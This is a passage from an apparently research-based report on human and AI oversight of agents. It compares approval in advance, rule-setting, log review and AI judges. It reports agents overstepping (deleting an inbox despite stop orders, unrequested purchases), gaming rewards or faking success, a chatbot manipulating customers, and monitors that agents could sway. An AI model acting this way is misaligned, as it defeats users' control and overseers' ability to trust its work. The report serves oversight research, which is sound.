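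So judging in hindsight is better when a single step can fool the reviewer and the result comes from a source the agent can't tamper with, as it did in the television example. Approval in advance is better when the agent can affect how the result is measured and the reviewer understands the steps well enough to judge them. It also has an advantage when one failure would be disastrous, since training on real results means letting some failures happen. Neither policy is enough if the agent can both mislead the reviewer and tamper with the records.

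A developer using MONA must also decide how much work counts as one step. Lindner suggests the longest stretch in which the agent couldn't do catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible. An agent might work for an hour before someone judges its approach, instead of working for a day and being judged on the result. A longer step gives the agent more room both to find good strategies and to deceive.

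### Rerunning the task from the same step

A developer can also judge a step by returning to the moment just after it, letting the agent finish the task many times, and counting the successes, so that the judgment doesn't rely on one lucky or unlucky result. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this method to label steps in mathematics without human labellers. They had a model complete each partial solution eight times. A step's "soft" score is the share of completions that reached the right answer, and its "hard" score is 1 if any of them did and 0 otherwise.

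They used hard scores to train a reward model, then used that model to train Mistral-7B, a small language model. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on primary-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on harder ones. When trained with a reward model based on final answers instead, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

Hard scores would be useless for the database changes in the earlier example, where careful work succeeded 95% of the time and careless work 80%. The chance that eight careless attempts all fail is 0.2⁸, or about one in 400,000, so nearly every careless step would score 1. Soft scores can separate the two, given enough reruns. With n reruns of each, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

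√((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.20) / n) = √(0.2075 / n)

With 20 reruns of each step, the standard error of the difference in success rates is about 0.10, so the true gap of 0.15 is about 1.5 standard errors. The careless step would do at least as well as the careful one about one time in ten. With 100 reruns of each, the gap is about 3.3 standard errors, and the careless step is very unlikely to match or beat the careful one. If the success rates were 99.9% and 99%, a gap of 3.3 standard errors would require nearly 1,500 reruns of each.

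Rerunning from every step takes a lot of compute. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that completing nearly a million mathematical steps eight times each took about 23,040 hours on A100 processors. At the same rate, 100 completions per step would take 288,000 hours. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a faster way to find the first mistake. It reruns from the middle of a solution, and if no attempt succeeds, it searches the first half. A 64-step solution then needs about six rounds of reruns instead of 64. But this method assumes that a mistake prevents later attempts from succeeding, and most careless database changes succeed.

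Reruns can also mislabel steps. As *Beyond the First Error* explains, a correct step looks wrong if the model is too weak to finish the solution from there, and a wrong step looks right if the model later corrects the mistake. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a reward model trained on rerun labels was the best at choosing among eight finished solutions but the worst at locating mistakes, while one trained on human labels was the worst at choosing and the best at locating mistakes. This makes sense because reruns measure the chance of eventual success, which a sloppy step may barely change.

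Rerunning the task from an agent's step also has a limit: it averages out the luck that comes after the step but keeps every hidden fact about the situation the same. If the customer table feeds a billing job that the agent had no way of discovering, the merge will break billing in all 100 reruns, and a sound decision will get a score of zero. Measuring decision quality would require copies of the system with and without the hidden job, in realistic proportions. As in the loan experiment, scoring steps by how another model finishes the task can also bring back the cheating that MONA prevents. More reruns would not fix this, because they would only measure more precisely how often the cheating succeeds.

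### Step-level credit for agents

Agents' tasks are also harder to rerun than mathematics problems. To rerun one, the developer has to restore every file, database and account to its earlier state, and can't unsend an email that has reached a customer. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls labels made by rerunning tasks unreliable, and infeasible for long, complex agent tasks.

Several methods from 2026 are therefore designed to extract more information from runs the developer already has. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) refines the estimated value of individual steps in hindsight. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts how much weight each step's score gets. It relies on that score when results vary mainly because of the step, and more on the score for the whole run when they vary mainly because of what happened later.

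In a simplified version of this calculation, where careful and careless database changes are equally common, the difference between them accounts for only about 5% of the variation in single results. A trainer who gave one failed merge full weight would therefore be training the agent mostly on luck. The share rises to about 52% for averages of 20 reruns and about 84% for averages of 100.

*AdaStep* reports consistent improvements with three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mixes scores for steps and whole runs, but sets the mixture by how low a probability the model assigned to its own response. Its method had the highest average success rates of the methods compared on the household and shopping tasks. Both methods still train the agent on results,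 so they can't help if it has found a way to fake success.

Scoring steps with a learned model has the opposite weakness. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that an agent trained directly on such scores can exploit the scoring model's mistakes without reasoning any better. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses step scores only to decide which partial runs get more attempts, and bases the reward on the final outcome. A step that is scored too highly can then waste some computing time, but it earns the agent no reward unless the task succeeds.

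## Approving each action or setting rules beforehand: studies of people supervising agents

Approval in advance protects people only if the overseer refuses the bad steps. MONA's tests used AI models or precalculated scores as overseers. Several studies from 2026 looked at how well people do this job, and whether they do it better by judging each action as it comes up or by setting rules before the agent starts.

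### Three ways to supervise the same day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving an agent permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. It sorted out their email and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Eleven actions were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven went further, which Yan calls overreach. For example, the assistant tried to buy $12 travel insurance, permanently delete an old timesheet and read the user's private messages.

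One group decided whether to allow or deny each action. In the second group, an AI model let eight routine actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

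| | Approve every action | Answer escalations | Write rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions allowed, out of 7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. In Yan's adjusted comparison, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% interval 8 to 32) and about 15 points less than those who answered escalations (3 to 26). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule writers after random assignment had ended, but the first gap was slightly larger (25 points) in the original random sample. All three groups let the agent do nearly all of the required work, so indiscriminate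 refusal explains little of the difference.

Writing rules didn't clearly save time either. The rule writers spent 13 seconds less in total than people who approved every action, a difference that could be due to chance. Based on the published totals, they spent about 31 seconds writing the rules and 98 seconds answering prompts. If they reused the rules the next day and behaved the same way, they would save about 44 seconds compared with approving every action. Yan also expects the savings to add up over time.

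### Rules that postponed the decision

The rules blocked so little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, and usually said yes when the assistant asked. They approved 67% of the overreach actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action and 46% among those who answered escalations. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the rule-writing group.

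People who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, so the people still answering prompts may have been the more permissive ones. This can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of overreach still went ahead when we count every action a "never" rule blocked as a refusal and every action an "allow" rule let through as an approval. Among people who reviewed each action, 40% went ahead. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already been careful. Yan's experiment can't test this, because the three designs differed in several ways at once.

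"Ask" makes sense when a single rule would cover both useful and harmful actions. A developer who wrote "never change the live database" would block the customer merge, while "allow" would also let the agent delete the customer table. But this doesn't fully explain the participants' choices. For private data, 23 of the 35 chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never", even though every private-data action in Yan's script was overreach and "never" would have blocked no useful work. The participants didn't know what requests were coming, and they might have found it easier to commit to a narrower rule, such as one limited to a particular recipient or amount.

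Rules also work only if the software applies them correctly. Yan sorted the experiment's 18 actions into categories by hand, but separately built a classifier that sorts an agent's tools automatically. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

### What the task requires and what the person wants

Yan judged the results by two standards: whether the task authorised the action, and whether the result matched the participant's earlier preference. Before the day began, every participant had answered eight questions about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about first or never do.

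The two standards can conflict in either direction. The user had asked for a ride to the airport, so booking one for $35 was authorised, but some people would still want the assistant to check before spending money. The user had not asked for travel insurance, so buying it was overreach, but a participant might be glad to have it and would not necessarily be making a mistake by approving it.

How badly the rule writers did depends on the standard used. Results matched earlier preferences about 75% of the time among people who approved each action and 74% among those who answered escalations. The rule writers did no better than the escalation group, but not reliably worse. They did clearly worse at keeping the agent to its task.

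People also changed their minds between writing the rules and answering later prompts. Rule writers received 56 prompts about overreach actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. Seventeen of the 35 did this at least once, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Nobody had learned of a good or bad result in the meantime. The later question was more specific, giving an amount or a recipient, so some of these changes may have been sensible. Others may have come from not wanting to interrupt an assistant that was getting things done. A company that trained an agent on these verdicts would teach it different limits depending on whether it used the earlier rules or the later answers.

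### Approval fatigue

Yan's participants only had to supervise, and they answered at most 18 prompts. Real users can face hundreds while trying to finish other work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, a figure the company later put at 97%. These rates don't prove inattention, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

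A better test is to show people a command they ought to refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

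The testers weren't working on their own code and had little at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. Anthropic doesn't say that it randomised when the command appeared, and people who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Still, even the early refusal rate was low.

An approval given this way is very weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous, and that a reviewer approves 97% of harmless commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones. After an approval, the chance that the command is dangerous is

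(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.0089

so the approval lowers it from 1% to about 0.9%. The two approval rates come from different groups of people, but small changes to them wouldn't alter the conclusion.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which an AI model checks each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, regardless of session length. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison. An earlier version of auto mode also missed 17% of a smaller set of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

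The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to win approval, as the shop chatbot in RLHS learned to do with customers. Including the agent's messages and tool outputs made the checker worse at detecting agents that overstepped.

Human reviewers often see only a bare command, with no account of what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, such as a request to run a setup script with no indication of what was in it, which even a careful reader couldn't judge.

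Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". People probably overstate their own diligence. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away.

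Salerno and her colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of a stable preference, since the user may just have been tired or on a deadline.

### Passing tests as proof

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Besides approving actions, the developers controlled agents in advance with settings and written instructions, planned the work with them, sometimes watched them live, and reviewed the results.

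The participants rarely watched agents work live. Most gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they could skip to the result. When an agent went wrong partway through, some found it easier to start again than to correct it. Participants talked most about reviewing finished work, which was also hard because they hadn't written the code and had to reread it after each round of fixes.

So the developers took shortcuts. Some judged the work by the agent's plan, and many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that if the tests were guaranteed to capture the requirements, people could treat the code as "a complete black box" and never read it. Another, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, had shipped a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

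A test result arrives after the work is done, but it covers only what somebody thought to test. A merge can pass every test on the customer table and still break the billing job. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where people tended to miss the defects as on tasks where people tended to find them.

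Not everyone relied on shortcuts. One developer approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, and several were stricter with established products than with prototypes. The interviewees were experienced users at well-funded companies, and agents now take on much longer tasks than these developers gave them. When a run lasts all day, a developer who relies on a plan or a test suite leaves far more of the agent's work unread.

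### Questions in the middle of a run

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, studied a broader group of users by having an AI model classify 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. The model identified what the user cared about in each post, such as cost or control, and whether the user had got it. Users had got what they cared about in 68% of the posts mainly about how well the agent did a task, but in only 29% of those mainly about the work of supervising it.

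Ma and colleagues distinguish a gate, a record and a request. A gate is a limit the user sets once, such as one user's rule that "nothing sends without a human". A record lets the user check the work afterwards. A request makes the user answer a question while the agent is working. Users seemed content with gates and records but resented requests, especially about things they had already approved. One complained that a computer kept asking permission to do what its owner had just told it to do. Another never saw the approval windows because the agent was running on a machine without a screen.

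This preference is less certain than the size of the study suggests, because the researchers inferred it from 40 short excerpts on the subject, not from the full set of posts. Users also don't appear to dislike being asked for approval in general. In posts about human oversight, which included approval gates, they had got what they cared about 68% of the time, compared with 55% overall.

An experiment in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) suggests the opposite. Salerno and colleagues report that its 48 participants preferred confirming some intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, since an early mistake can spoil every later step. The two findings are compatible if people want to be asked at a few points where an error would be serious, but resent being asked about each routine step.

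Neither preference shows when people judge best. The people who wrote rules in Yan's study felt as much in control as the other groups, but they let through the most overreach. An approval gate also counts as one only if software enforces it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent still started deleting messages from her inbox and ignored her instructions to stop.

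### Keeping the plan that the developer approved

Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and a plan gives the reviewer more information than a single command does. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users surely reject some plans because they want a better draft rather than because they see a danger, but they do seem to engage with plans.

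People can approve plans as carelessly as commands. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners in *WAYPOINT*. Six described skimming plans or limiting the time they spent on them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result later. One had got used to pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

The researchers then built Waypoint, an extension for a code editor. It has the agent write a plan that lists its assumptions, the alternatives it rejected and the checks that will show whether each stage worked. The developer can comment on any part, change it or send it back. When the developer accepts the plan, Waypoint saves a read-only copy with the comments, so anyone can later compare the finished work with the accepted plan.

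Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark app, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising the plan with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. With Waypoint, they also asked for tests or other evidence more often (20 times compared with 6) and more often corrected what the software should do (15 times compared with 7).

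Agents then carried out all 32 plans. Felder and colleagues found that agents followed 31 of the 33 changes developers had requested in the Waypoint plans, but only 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored in ordinary plans concerned testing, final checks or delivering the work in stages. Because the two sets of requests differed, the comparison suggests that Waypoint helps but doesn't reliably measure how much.

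All 32 versions passed the researchers' tests for the requested features, as did 16 more that agents wrote without a plan. One of the ordinary versions passed even though the agent had stopped early and left out the planned web and mobile changes. A reviewer who relied only on the tests would have accepted it, but could have noticed the missing changes by comparing it with the approved plan.

Waypoint also made developers more willing to let the agent proceed, with an average of 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.4. But they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. The clearer checks may justify the extra confidence, or the confidence may come partly from the document being more convincing.

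The saved plan resembles a sealed verdict, a judgement that a reviewer records before the outcome and can't change afterwards. With the plan on record, a developer couldn't falsely claim after a failed merge that it had included a check on the billing job. They could still claim that they had always thought the merge was risky, because accepting a plan doesn't require them to write down how likely it is to fail.

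### The same approval with a different ending

Audit supervisors gave lower ratings to investigations that found nothing, even when they had approved the work themselves. None of the three experiments described in detail here tested whether people would stand by their approval of an agent's action if it went badly. Yan's participants learned only whether each action had gone ahead, Anthropic's dangerous commands never ran, and the developers who used Waypoint never saw the finished code. The interviews and Reddit posts came from people who often knew how the agent's actions had turned out, but nobody varied the result while keeping the agent's decision the same.

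Yan came close to testing whether an action's outcome changes how people judge it after approving it. At the end of the day, participants saw the actions that had gone ahead and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure", though Yan doesn't report the answers. A future experiment could tell participants how an action turned out before asking that question. Of the people who had let the assistant announce their trip publicly, half could learn that a friend saw the post and offered them a place to stay, and half that a burglar saw it and broke into their empty house. If the second group more often said that the post was not what they wanted, the difference would show how much the outcome had changed their view of an action they had all approved.

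## Reviewing the record after the run: what people and AI judges find in an agent's log

After a run, a reviewer usually has the result, a log of the steps and the agent's own summary. For the customer merge, these might be a table with 400 fewer rows, a list of every command and its output, and the agent's statement that the merge worked and all checks passed. The table doesn't show whether the agent took a backup first. The summary is quick to read, but the agent chose what to put in it. The reviewer can learn much more from the log, without relying on memory, but still has to find the few lines that matter.

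### Wrong answers from sensible-looking steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people review an agent's record after a run, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and summaries beside screenshots of the pages it visited.

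In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online cart, list a website's tuna appetizers, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended in a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 about the aquarium. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

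Participants found the log long and repetitive, so the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. Two were a flowchart of the agent's steps and a written explanation with links to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, such as that the family lived outside the state. Participants then judged finished runs, some with right answers and some with wrong ones.

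They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the specification, which also took the longest to use. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers support the ranking. They often wrote that the agent's process seemed logical. A flowchart can show that the agent went to the right page without showing that it misread the price. Similarly, "take a backup, test on a copy, run the merge" is a sensible sequence even if the agent backed up the wrong database.

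For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log, so that clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged four runs with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages and averages.

| | Ordinary display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
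| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new display. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because nobody using it rejected a right answer. People who recognised an error did so faster, but there were so few cases that the difference could be due to chance. People who missed an error were more confident with the new display, but the evidence for this is only slightly stronger, with a 95% interval for the effect that runs from almost nothing to very large.

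The display's check marks may explain some of that confidence. A green mark meant that the agent had met a requirement according to its own log. If the log was wrong, the researchers kept the mistake, as an automatic display probably would. Participants therefore saw the agent's own account in a more convincing form.

### Standards that change during the review

Some participants in the first study changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw what the agent had done. They added dishes after reading the menu, or asked for a different format after seeing the one they had requested. One participant had asked for every tuna appetizer, noticed that the agent had found five of the six, and called that "probably good enough". Three people noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day. One wanted the calculation based on the average price, one on the highest and one on weekends only.

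It's reasonable for people to learn what they want by seeing an attempt, as they often do, but a verdict at the end of a run may then use a standard that didn't exist at the beginning. Suppose a developer sees the merged customer table and decides that the agent should have kept the older of each pair of addresses. If the developer marks the run down for this, the company would be training the agent on a requirement that nobody had given it. Recording the original request separately from later changes would let a reviewer score the run against each.

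### Doing one's own research

A careful reviewer might also check the agent's claims against other sources. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and estimated again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a third estimate.

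On average, research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did some good. But they chose the right answer 73% to 74% of the time, about as often as if they had always agreed with GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up, which didn't help.

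Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and verifying each one can make the whole answer seem more reliable. After the merge, a developer might confirm that the row count fell, no names are missing and the application loads, but these checks would not show whether the billing job still works.

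The study can't show how much harm came from seeing GPT-4's answer first. Only ten people did the research without seeing it, and the researchers didn't randomly assign them. Their average score was also 73%, but their scores varied widely. Two scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored lower than nearly all of them.

### Finding the decisions worth checking

If people can't read everything and tend to check the wrong things, software could choose what to show them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that sorts a log into groups, each containing the user's request, the agent's actions and its reply, with links to the original lines. It does something similar with code. An AI monitor reads the groups and lists the decisions the user should check.

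One of their tests used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor saw the log only up to that objection and had to identify the decision that prompted it. On average, eight AI models cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 51% of sessions with the ordinary log and 56% with the sorted log, and every model improved. The difference between short and long sessions was larger. For three of the models, the average with ordinary logs was 67% in the shortest third of sessions and 42% in the longest third, although long sessions may also be harder for reasons other than length.

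In another test, the researchers made 500 software changes that contradicted the documentation but still passed the existing tests. The tool evidently helped monitors find the changed code more than it helped them understand it. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average score for locating the code rose from 0.41 to 0.56 with the tool, while their average score for explaining what the change did rose from 0.41 to 0.44.

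Sun and colleagues also added the tool to OpenAI's Codex, with reviews at three points. Before a plan runs, the agent checks it for unresolved choices that could substantially affect the work. If the plan later changes, the agent checks whether the change needs more testing or the user's approval. Before reporting, it checks whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

Researchers tested the reviews on five research tasks. In one, the plan listed two measures of success but didn't rank them, and the agent asked the user which mattered more before starting. In another, the agent traced an apparent improvement to test data that had leaked into the training data, and discarded the result. In a third, it reported that it had checked a connection only against a saved response, not a live one. Without the reviews, the agent disclosed none of the five problems.

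The user had to be asked about the two measures before seeing the scores, because afterward they could pick the one on which the agent had done better. But we can't tell from five selected cases how often such reviews would bother people needlessly. And the benchmark tested AI monitors, not whether people who read the monitors' findings reach better verdicts.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Companies increasingly have AI models give verdicts too, because agents produce more runs than people can read. A single accuracy figure can hide what kind of mistakes such a judge makes. Signal detection theory separates two qualities of a judge. Sensitivity is how well the judge tells flawed work from sound work, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem the judge needs before rejecting the work.

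If H is the share of flawed runs that the judge rejects and F is the share of sound runs that it rejects, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The value of c is negative for judges who reject readily and positive for those who approve readily. Suppose four judges each review 100 flawed merges and 100 sound ones.

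| Judge | Flawed merges rejected | Sound merges rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 98 | 50 | 74% | 2.1 | −1.0 |
| Lenient | 50 | 2 | 74% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Less perceptive | 74 | 26 | 74% | 1.3 | 0 |

Three of the judges are each 74% accurate, but for different reasons. The suspicious and lenient judges can tell good merges from bad as well as the balanced judge can, so they need only a different threshold. The less perceptive judge needs better evidence or more ability.

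### When an account of the steps makes a judge suspicious

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Beyond Accuracy* to study five AI models as judges of an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each recommended restaurant either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one, and the judge could always see a review that revealed any fault. The researchers varied how much the assistant said about its own work, from nothing to a detailed account claiming it had double-checked the requirement in question.

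The judges caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, with or without a confident account. But they wrongly rejected 60% of the good ones when given the most detailed account, up from 39% with no account, and their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. They were no worse at telling good recommendations from bad (d′ rose from 2.4 to 2.7), but they became more inclined to reject (c fell from −0.9 to −1.6).

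The effect varied greatly between models. Qwen3-Next-80B's wrongful rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%, and the model was about as confident in these rejections as in its correct approvals. Two Claude Opus models showed no reliable change. Some wrongful rejections occurred because the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, so judges couldn't connect the evidence to the recommendation. Adding the names cut Qwen's rate to 65% with the most detailed account, but in three of the five models wrongful rejections still rose as the account got longer.

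Whether extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how much more harmful a missed error is than a false alarm. Chen and colleagues consider 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed. At the rates they measured, judges who saw no account would miss 7 errors and raise 195 false alarms, while judges who saw a detailed one would miss none and raise 300. The detailed account is therefore worth including only if a missed error is more than 105/7 = 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 5% of the recommendations were flawed, a missed error would have to be about 285 times as harmful. A company might consider missed errors that harmful for commands that could delete a live database, but probably wouldn't for routine edits.

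### What a judge misses without the steps

The accounts in that experiment contained only claims, and the evidence was visible without them, but a real log contains evidence that may appear nowhere else. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested what happens when a judge doesn't see that evidence. The test used 100 correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent and 300 copies with one planted fault each, such as a refund issued without checking whether the customer was eligible.

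Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. An AI judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply could not tell runs with these faults from correct ones. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often. These flags came from its tendency to reject correct runs, which it did a third of the time.

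When Mohammadi gave the same model the full log and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But it caught only 9 of 50 cases in which the agent had added an invented promise to its reply. The model caught fewer of the 200 faults when it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, so the instructions mattered as well as the log. A smaller model flagged every correct run even with the full log. The runs were about six steps long and had at most one fault each, so the perfect score on the 200 faults may not hold for longer runs.

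Even judges that can see the whole run may give the end too much weight. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that AI judges of phone agents sometimes failed successful runs because they relied on the last screenshot and overlooked proof of success in earlier ones.

### Hindsight in AI judges

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, compared AI judges' verdicts in foresight and hindsight. The agents worked in a text-based household simulation, on tasks such as heating a mug and then putting it on a table. Six models rated whether a step had helped achieve the goal, first after seeing the run only up to that step, then after seeing the whole run with any label stating the outcome removed. The average rating from JEV, a commercial model, rose from 0.41 to 0.59 out of 1, and the other five models also gave higher ratings in hindsight.

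The rise may come from judges understanding the step better rather than from bias. Walking away from the table with a cold mug looks like a mistake until the agent reaches the microwave. But all of the runs in this comparison had succeeded, and a judge could probably tell that from the log. Without the same comparison for failed runs, there is no way to know how much of the rise came from understanding the step and how much from knowing that the run had succeeded.

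The wording of the question strongly affected JEV's ratings. When the researchers showed it whole runs and asked at each step whether the task would succeed, steps that completed part of the task averaged 0.63 and steps that changed nothing averaged 0.58, because the run's result largely determined the rating of every step. When they asked whether each step had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30.

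Liu and colleagues then trained a small agent using these ratings together with rewards for completing the task. The agent completed 83% of test tasks when JEV had rated whether each step helped, and 69% when JEV had predicted success. Training on final results alone gave 73%, so adding the predictions of success lowered the completion rate.

A step can help even if it was a bad decision, though. A company that wants to train an agent to be careful would have to ask a third question, whether the step was a good decision. Liu and colleagues didn't test that question, and they didn't show judges the same steps with two different endings, as Baron and Hershey did with the bypass operation.

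Other studies give reason to expect that knowing how a run ended would affect verdicts on it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports that Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that language models' judgements of patients' histories shifted with the outcome in a way consistent with hindsight bias. AI judges can also defer to someone else's conclusion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge shown a mistaken opinion from an earlier review could reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts, even though it had tools to check the run.

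Telling a model to ignore what it has learned may not stop it from using that knowledge. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that models often used later knowledge when told to answer as if it were an earlier date. An AI judge that has read about the failed billing job may likewise struggle to judge the merge only on what was known that afternoon.

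## Warning reviewers, hiding the outcome and recording a verdict first: which corrections work

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome takes almost no effort, and Fischhoff tried it as early as 1975. Other corrections control what the reviewer sees. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments on reducing errors of judgement in general. Thirty-two tried to change the person deciding, through training, warnings or feedback. Sixty-two changed the decision itself or how people received the information, and six did both. None compared the two approaches directly, so ranking the corrections means combining evidence from experiments with different tasks.

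### Warnings and instructions

Warnings about hindsight bias have "no discernible effect", according to Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*. Gordon's master's thesis, *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (2014), surveys attempted corrections and reports no benefit from detailed explanations of the bias, cash rewards for accuracy, group discussion, or feedback followed by another try. Adding a line about hindsight to a company's review guidelines, or calling a meeting to discuss a failed merge, probably won't make verdicts fairer on its own.

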